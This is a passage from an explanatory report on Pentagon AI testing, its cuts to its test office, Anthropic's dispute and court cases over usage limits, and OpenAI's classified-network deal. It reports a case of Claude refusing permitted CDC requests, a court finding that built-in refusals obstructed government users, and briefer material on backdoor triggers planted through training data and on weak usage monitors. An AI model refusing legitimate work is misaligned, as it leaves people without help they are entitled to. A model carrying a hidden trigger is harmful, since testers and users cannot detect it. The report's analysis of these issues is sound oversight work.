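Government tests of civilian models mainly check for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The Pentagon's process, called test and evaluation, checks whether a system works for the people who will use it in war. Congress created an independent office in 1983 to oversee the most important part of this testing, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Labs still do most of their own testing, so they could plausibly learn from a customer with this testing tradition.

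### From requirements to fielding

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), testers start planning while officials are still deciding how to buy a system, so that its requirements are "measurable and testable". For example, a requirement to find 90 percent of enemy trucks at two kilometers, by day and night, with at most one false alarm an hour, is easier to test than a requirement to find them reliably.

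Next, in developmental testing, contractor and government engineers try out the design while it is still fairly cheap to change. In operational testing, government testers take over from the contractor. They give a finished version to trained operators and make the conditions as realistic as they can, including extreme weather, jamming and cyberattacks.

Each armed service has its own test organizations. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "test office") oversees their operational testing and by law approves the test plans for major programs, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The test office reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the managers who want the program to succeed. A senior official then decides whether to go ahead with production and must consider the test reports, but a bad report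 does not automatically stop a program. Most autonomous weapons also need the senior review in Directive 3000.09.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adapts operational testing to AI. Its best idea is a set of test data that developers never see, which shares no examples with their training data and includes unfamiliar situations. Testers must also judge the operator and the software together, and check whether the operator can predict what the software will do and notices when it goes wrong. Testers keep helping to monitor the system after troops start using it.

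But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes every chatbot the labs sell. The Pentagon promised to extend the manual once testing methods mature, but it is unclear whether it has done so. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves testing problems specific to generative AI to later editions. So the Pentagon's most detailed public rules on testing AI were written for an older kind of system, such as software that labels objects in drone video.

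### What a lab does before release

A frontier lab goes through similar stages, but in most of them the lab is checking its own work.

| Stage | Pentagon | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Measurable targets for a particular job | The lab's own limits on severe dangers, with few targets for any particular job |
| Developmental testing | Engineers from the contractor and the government | The lab's staff, using benchmarks and red-teaming |
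| Operational testing | Government testers, trained operators and a simulated enemy | Outside testers whom the lab invites, and trials with some customers |
| Decision to field or release | A senior official who has the test reports | The lab's own managers |
| Afterward | Monitoring, and new tests after important changes | Monitoring of live use, and frequent updates |

The widest gap is in operational testing. Outside testers of a lab's model mostly look for dangerous knowledge or ways around its safeguards. They rarely check whether a nurse or an intelligence officer makes better decisions with the model than without it. Labs have one big advantage in the volume of testing they can do. They can run thousands of automated tests overnight and learn from millions of real conversations, while a weapons tester may have only a few missiles to fire.

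### The cost of ruling out rare failures

Suppose a tester wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

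Setting 3/n equal to 1 in 10,000 gives n = 30,000. At ten test missions a day, a drone crew would need more than eight years to fly that many. If the drone failed once, the crew would need about 47,000 missions to support the same claim. For the same reason, Anthropic could learn little about false alarms from the roughly 80 harmless prompts in its nuclear classifier test.

Chatbots are much cheaper to test than drones. A lab can put 30,000 prompts to a model in an afternoon, though a person or another model has to grade the answers. But a limit of one failure per 10,000 answers is not very strict for a popular product. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users asked one question a day, that limit would allow 130 failures a day.

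### Why clean results can mislead

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a general-purpose model. If a lab produces its 30,000 prompts by rewording 30 questions, it may learn little more than it would from 30 trials, for which the formula gives 3/30, or 10 percent.

Conditions can also change after the test. Suppose a model summarizes intercepted radio messages. It gets every clear message right but gets one garbled message in 50 wrong. In the test, one message in 1,000 is garbled, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000, and 30,000 trials would more likely than not turn up no failures. Then a war starts, the enemy jams the radios, and one message in five is garbled. The failure rate is now 1 in 250, or 200 times what it was in the test, although the model is the same.

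If one phrasing in a million makes the model fail, random testing will probably miss it, but an enemy can search for it deliberately and, after finding it, use it repeatedly. Testers also have to start over with every new version of the model, unless they have good reason to think that the old results still apply. The Department of Defense guidebook lists several of these difficulties, including models' sensitivity to small changes in input and the rapid pace of updates, and concludes that they make it harder to generalize from any particular test.

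The usual answer is to keep testing and monitoring systems continuously after release, an approach that the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) backed. Monitoring often catches a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a badly drafted memo but not for an air strike.

### The case for military discipline

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is quoted in a 2025 DefenseScoop article arguing for thorough testing. He was happy for officers to "play around" with the labs' models, but before anyone used them in operations, he wanted the companies to share their internal test results and the government to be able to run its own tests. He expected "serious consequences" when models made things up in intelligence analysis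 or war plans, although only some uses were a matter of life and death.

DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon how it had vetted the four labs' models before awarding the 2025 contracts. A defense official answered that the Pentagon was "exercising risk management practices" and would assess risks during the prototyping work, then declined to say more. Shanahan called this a missed opportunity. He thought the official should simply have promised to work closely with the companies on testing.

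His argument is about protecting the military, and any benefit to civilians would be indirect. A demanding customer could make a lab measure things it has little commercial reason to measure, such as how often tired staff accept a wrong answer from the AI, which a hospital would also want to know. Test data that the lab's engineers had never seen would also make it harder for the lab to fool itself about how well its system works.

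There seems to be no public example of a lab changing how it tests its civilian models because of the Pentagon's test and evaluation process. The closest is red-teaming, a term from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the enemy, but the labs probably picked it up from cybersecurity, well before their 2025 contracts. The nuclear classifier shows that a lab can use a security agency's expertise, but that help came from the Energy Department rather than the Pentagon.

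Of the four labs, only Anthropic answered DefenseScoop's questions. It cited its own "rigorous safety testing", its scores on public leaderboards and its certification under an international standard for managing AI, all of which it could also show any civilian customer. It gave no details of testing with or for the Pentagon.

Anthropic also said that it does not share its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Shanahan thought access to the weights would be "a big deal", because the government could then do much more than query the model. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should seek such access in contracts for the systems it covers. Labs have good reason to guard their weights, since anyone who copies them has the model, but this security rule conflicts with a standard military method.

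### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon has meanwhile been weakening the institution that labs might learn from. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Authorized civilian positions fell more steeply, from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross used a higher starting figure of 126 in their letter to Hegseth.

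The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of staffing. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract.

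Some programs may avoid the test office altogether. The Pentagon has a fast-track route for building and fielding weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programs on that route were on the oversight list, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Some of the test office's staff feared that the armed services could use the route to escape testing.

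The office also removed its public annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Lab engineers who want to learn from decades of weapons testing have therefore lost one of the easiest places to start.

These findings concern weapons in general, and few of the programs are likely to be chatbots. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is closer to the labs' products, since its job includes testing and monitoring AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. GAO found that a council that coordinates the same work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*,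 2026). Since that gap began under the Biden administration, Hegseth's preference for speed can't fully explain it. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the test office that were slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Warren and Norcross complained that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, but the two lawmakers say the Pentagon is not doing so.

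The frustration with delay is easier to defend than the cuts. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapons programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first working capability. An AI model would be obsolete long before then. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael has argued that the military used too little AI in the past. Delay can also lead to deaths if it leaves troops with worse tools.

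But GAO does not think testing is the main cause of the delays. It said testing is often just the "canary in the coal mine", because programs start with unrealistic plans and the tests expose them. If GAO is right, removing testers will leave many of the plans just as unrealistic, and the Pentagon will discover the problems later.

### Are commercial models good enough for critical work?

Khlaaf argued in the same 2025 article that the four labs' models would probably not meet the usual standards for defense systems, judging by public evaluation results. She also said that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed before awarding the contracts, and that commercial models are a greater security threat than models built for the military.

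Khlaaf's strongest argument is about security. Labs train their models on vast amounts of text from the web, and an enemy could have planted some of it. Planted text might create a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only in particular circumstances. Thirty thousand trials without misbehavior would provide almost no assurance against a trigger that no tester happened to type. Khlaaf also warned that if the military trains a commercial model further on sensitive data, outsiders may be able to extract that data from the model's answers.

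Her claim about defense standards is harder to assess because she did not name a threshold. The acceptable error rate also depends on what the model is used for. A rate that is tolerable in a first draft of a travel policy could be disastrous in a list of targets. Models built for the military don't always perform well either, as Project Maven's early software showed. But a purpose-built system has a defined job, so testers can at least write a requirement for it and find out whether it fails.

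This suggests approving a model for one use at a time, with much stricter tests for targeting than for paperwork. Khlaaf replies that the two are hard to keep apart. A summary that omits a date may end up in an intelligence report, and the report may be used in a plan, by which time nobody remembers that a chatbot wrote the summary. She is probably right, so a sensible test would follow the model's output to the decisions it affects.

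### Commercial habits in military testing

There is better evidence that commercial practice influences the Pentagon. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on the government's top secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Hegseth's January 2026 strategy allows 30 days. It also promises to judge success through "continuous field experimentation", by giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and updating it quickly. Consumer software companies work in much the same way. Michael said the Pentagon would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

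Some of this borrowing is sensible. The military's AI testing manual requires model cards, which are short documents on what a model can and can't do. Researchers, mostly at Google, proposed them in 2019. CNAS (2025) recommended that military testers keep revising their performance measures, as AI developers do. GAO wants the Pentagon to copy leading companies by bringing in testers early, testing in repeated cycles and asking users for feedback throughout.

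GAO's version gives testers more to do, whereas Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the obstacles. In a speech about the strategy, he said that barriers including test and evaluation were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His waiver board can't waive the legally required approval of test plans for major programs, but it could presumably waive much of the AI testing manual.

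Under the strategy, future funding will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. Usage is a poor substitute for testing, because a tool that gives quick, confident but wrong answers could be very popular.

Releasing early and fixing later works fairly well for a consumer chatbot because the company can see failures and withdraw a bad version within hours. On a classified network, the military has to watch for failures itself. EconoTimes reported that in GAO's survey of ten military AI projects, three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output.

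## Anthropic's refusal of "any lawful use" and its exclusion from Pentagon work

Once a model is running on a classified network, a lab's contract is almost its only means of limiting how the military uses the model. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the company refused to drop those limits. Within a week Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers whose products endanger government systems, and shut it out of Pentagon contracts. Two courts have since issued opposite rulings on the designation. The emails and sworn statements in the court record make this the best documented dispute between a frontier lab and a military customer.

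### From negotiation to ultimatum

The Pentagon had been a satisfied customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a top secret clearance. The two red lines were in the company's terms the whole time.

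The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Hegseth's January 2026 memo made that term standard, extending the demand to every lab. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December to early March, Amodei and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording.

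Two incidents from those months later counted against Anthropic. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. They may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in approving operations. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use.

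Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

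Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

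### Anthropic's case for the two limits

In his February 26 statement, Amodei wrote that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and cannot be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops. He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. DeepMind's 2018 pledge was stricter because it ruled out autonomous weapons however accurate they became.

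Testers could hardly rule out rare failures before a war in a model that picked its own targets, which supports Amodei. Although the Pentagon has its own testers and can decide for itself when a weapon is ready, it can also waive its review of autonomous weapons, and Hegseth has cut its test office. A contract term would have been harder for the Pentagon to waive on its own.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and most people have been protected because combining the records takes so much work. If an analyst needed a working day to piece together one person's life, a thousand analysts would need about a thousand years to cover every American adult. A model could do the same work far faster, and a contract for "any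 lawful use" would permit it without any change in the law.

This is a good argument for changing the law but a weaker one for letting a company supply the missing rule by contract, since voters cannot remove Amodei from his job. Still, a company does not normally have to sell its product for a purpose it thinks is wrong, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

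Hegseth's complaint about a company holding "veto power" over military operations is partly practical. Suppose an intelligence unit is following a foreign agent through an American city and wants Claude to search the records of 5,000 people the agent may have met. That may or may not be "mass" surveillance, and if the contract doesn't settle the question, an officer has to ask a lawyer, or perhaps Anthropic, while the agent gets away. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but thought a vendor's control over lawful uses makes operations too uncertain.

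The model could also refuse requests. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". In one known incident, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The incident is still useful to the Pentagon because it shows that a safeguard designed for the public can unintentionally obstruct a government agency, and in wartime there might be no time to fix the problem.

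A company that sells the army a missile does not get to choose the targets, but it does tell the army the range and temperatures at which the missile works. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is close to that kind of warning. Its limit on surveillance is not, because Claude may be fully capable of compiling profiles of people. Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was to what a government could do with such a tool. The Pentagon's argument about authority is therefore stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit.

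Neither part of the argument explains why the Pentagon had to call Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could have bought from another lab, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Before either court had ruled, the legal site Lawfare accepted that there were real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as Claude's vendor, but still thought the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

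The best defense of the designation is that canceling Anthropic's contract would not remove Claude from other software the Pentagon buys, since many of its suppliers may have built Claude into their products. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic without first investigating how each major contractor used Claude. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memo recommending the designation.

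### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the newer law, and the other case went to Lin in San Francisco. On March 26 she suspended the designation made under the older law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation made under the newer law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's court case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

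| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for Pentagon purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Must the act be hostile? | Yes | No |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 law |
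| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Warning before the decision | Required, since nothing was urgent | Could come later, since the need was urgent |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. The 2018 law doesn't use the word "adversary". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, the majority read "manipulate" in that law as skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, a lab that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both, however good its motives. The D.C. Circuit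 said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it must also mean subversion by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Whitford (2026) reported that Henderson had already called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Both readings of the text are defensible, but the majority's is very hard to limit. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the defense secretary could presumably find the same risk in any of them.

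The courts also viewed the technology differently. Lin relied on evidence, which the government did not dispute, that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon needs new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. Justice Department lawyers told her that the models are too "enormous and opaque" to be tested like hardware, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). Testing can indeed miss a hidden trigger, but this is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box", so the remaining objection was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic.

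The sharpest disagreement is over motive. The timing of the ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the conflict was already in the news by then, and other evidence supports Lin. After Hegseth had announced the designation, Michael wrote in a memo that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he told Anthropic that they were close to a deal, which he is unlikely to have done if he truly feared sabotage. Lin also saw a contradiction in the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. This argument is less convincing, since an army can badly need a product and still distrust its maker.

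The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was judging a much wider set of actions. Stopping the Federal Housing Finance Agency from using a chatbot doesn't protect a military network. Neither does forbidding an aircraft maker to use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon, a ban that the government's lawyers admitted no law authorized. Measures this broad look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit judged only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, which is closer to an ordinary, if harsh, purchasing decision. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that balancing the competing risks is a job for the president and the defense secretary.

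Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and Clearinghouse still listed it as open in mid-November. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling, but it is unclear whether it has. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon work, but civilian agencies may buy it and contractors may use it for other customers. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government have been better. In April, Amodei had what Anthropic described as constructive talks at the White House about its Mythos model, and four days after its court defeat in Washington, the company signed the White House's voluntary safety accord.

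### Claude in the Iran war

The war on Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump's order, when Claude was still on the Pentagon's systems under the six-month phase-out. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised on March 5 to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses Anthropic had supported.

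Claude's role in the war itself is less clear. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Claude was very probably available in the Maven Smart System at the time, since Michael later compared Claude with the models that replaced it there. That doesn't show which targets, if any, Claude helped find.

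Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. He was probably telling the truth, since the evidence before Lin was that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. For the same reason, we cannot infer from his answer whether Claude was involved.

Even if it was, the strike may not have crossed either red line. An officer who approves a target that Claude suggested is not using a fully autonomous weapon, and a strike on a school in Iran does not involve surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's two limits therefore did not cover a hurried person accepting a bad suggestion from Claude, which is one of the most likely ways for the model to contribute to civilian deaths.

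### Could Anthropic enforce its limits?

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to decline harmful requests, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop misuse, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has less protection. Lin's order describes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

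This evidence helped Anthropic in court because, without access to its model, the company could not sabotage it during a battle. The same lack of access means that Anthropic could not have stopped a forbidden use, and would probably not have known about one without a leak, a news report or an answer from a contractor. When one of its executives questioned a contractor, Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

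The contract still offered some protection. Military lawyers review contracts, so an official who wanted to use Claude to watch millions of Americans would have had to ignore a written ban or find another model. The Pentagon also probably would not have argued for months over a term with no effect, though it may have cared mostly about the principle.

A lab could instead train its limits into the model, so that the model refuses to direct a weapon on its own, whoever asks. The refusal would work even on a classified network that the lab can't monitor. But the Pentagon tests each version before installing it and could reject one that refused. The D.C. Circuit's decision also creates a legal danger, because the majority treated built-in restrictions as part of the risk. Henderson warned that, on this view, a contractor becomes a threat once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions"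 that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A lab that can enforce its limits may now face more legal risk than one that only writes them into a contract.

### What Anthropic kept, and what it cost

Anthropic had given up many of its earlier limits by the time of the ultimatum. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon went well beyond the exceptions of June 2024, and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks it offered to drop most of the remaining limits. In his statement refusing the ultimatum, Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". Anthropic was eager to supply the military but insisted on two limits, and it intended the second, on weapons, to last only until the technology improved.

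Anthropic also revised its responsible scaling policy in February 2026. That policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous, and it is separate from the usage policy that the Pentagon wanted to change. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the revision was connected to the dispute. Lin described months of emails and meetings between the two sides in detail and did not mention the scaling policy among the Pentagon's demands. The pressure might have made managers more willing to loosen other commitments, but that is only a guess.

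The financial cost is uncertain because the courts blocked the harshest measures early. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had good reason to estimate high because it was asking for an injunction. The estimate also depends on Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic staying in force, which it has not. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, repeats the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions, but the figure in Lin's order is a forecast.

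Anthropic did lose some business. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched from Claude to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the government's actions. The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The growth still suggests that a lab with strong commercial sales can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, provided that the government cannot also frighten away its other customers.

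Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, far less than the billions it said were at risk. Refusing became dangerous because the government threatened the company's other customers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any warning or findings, and AI researchers from rival labs filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson thought that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Lin suspended Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic after four weeks, but by then many defense contractors had begun looking for ways to stop using Claude.

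## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. It said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third. The Pentagon mostly did not give OpenAI what it was punishing Anthropic for demanding, though many people asked why it had. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid certain uses even where the law allows them. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", had the contract cite the laws it was relying on, and counted on its own technical controls to prevent uses that crossed its red lines but that those laws didn't prohibit.

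### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has released only extracts from the contract, most of them in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post from the day after the announcement. It lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems.

The clauses themselves are narrower. They prohibit using a model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A model also may not take over other high-stakes decisions if the same rules require a person to approve them. In intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle "private information" in line with several surveillance laws and the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. It may not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private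 information.

The weapons clause adds very little to existing policy. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, so a drone that had passed the Pentagon's review could pick its targets without breaking the clause. If OpenAI's red line on weapons is stricter than Pentagon policy, something other than this clause must make it stricter.

OpenAI responded by pointing to its technical controls. It provides the models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. It keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI said these measures would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon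 broke the terms.

A contract that relies on current law restricts the Pentagon only as much as that law does. OpenAI responded to this concern by saying that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The contract extracts support this only in part. They cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 for its testing requirements, but the clause on human control has no date. If a new directive required less human control, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 wording still applied, and the Pentagon could answer that "requires" means whatever its policy requires at the time. This became a practical question in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

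OpenAI also seems to have misjudged what the law already prohibited. When someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, whether the Pentagon could acquire or analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

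### Staff, users and the March amendments

Employees began organizing before OpenAI reached its agreement. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on February 27. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported signatures from 573 current Google employees and 93 from OpenAI a day later. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10.

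About six in seven of the letter's signers on February 28 worked at Google, so it is weaker evidence of a revolt inside OpenAI than the total suggests. But there was open concern at OpenAI too. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, a prominent researcher there, said it had become clear over the weekend that the agreement's original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about ways that AI could make surveillance possible within the law.

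Customers also reacted. ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after the announcement, to about four times the earlier rate, according to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). Without the earlier rate, we can't tell how many people left.

On Monday, March 2, Altman wrote to staff that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios reported that he had gone back to Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael to rework the contract. OpenAI published two new clauses that Monday.

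| | February 27 | March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | No published change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" | No intentional "domestic surveillance", including deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Data covered | "Private information" | Also "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Military intelligence agencies | No published exclusion | Pentagon "affirmed" that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
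| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | No published change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No takeover by a model where existing rules require human approval | No published change |

The most valuable change concerns purchased data. The February wording would have left location, web browsing and financial records from data brokers "up for grabs", in Axios's phrase. Fortune (2026) reported that the new terms covered phone location records and data from fitness apps.

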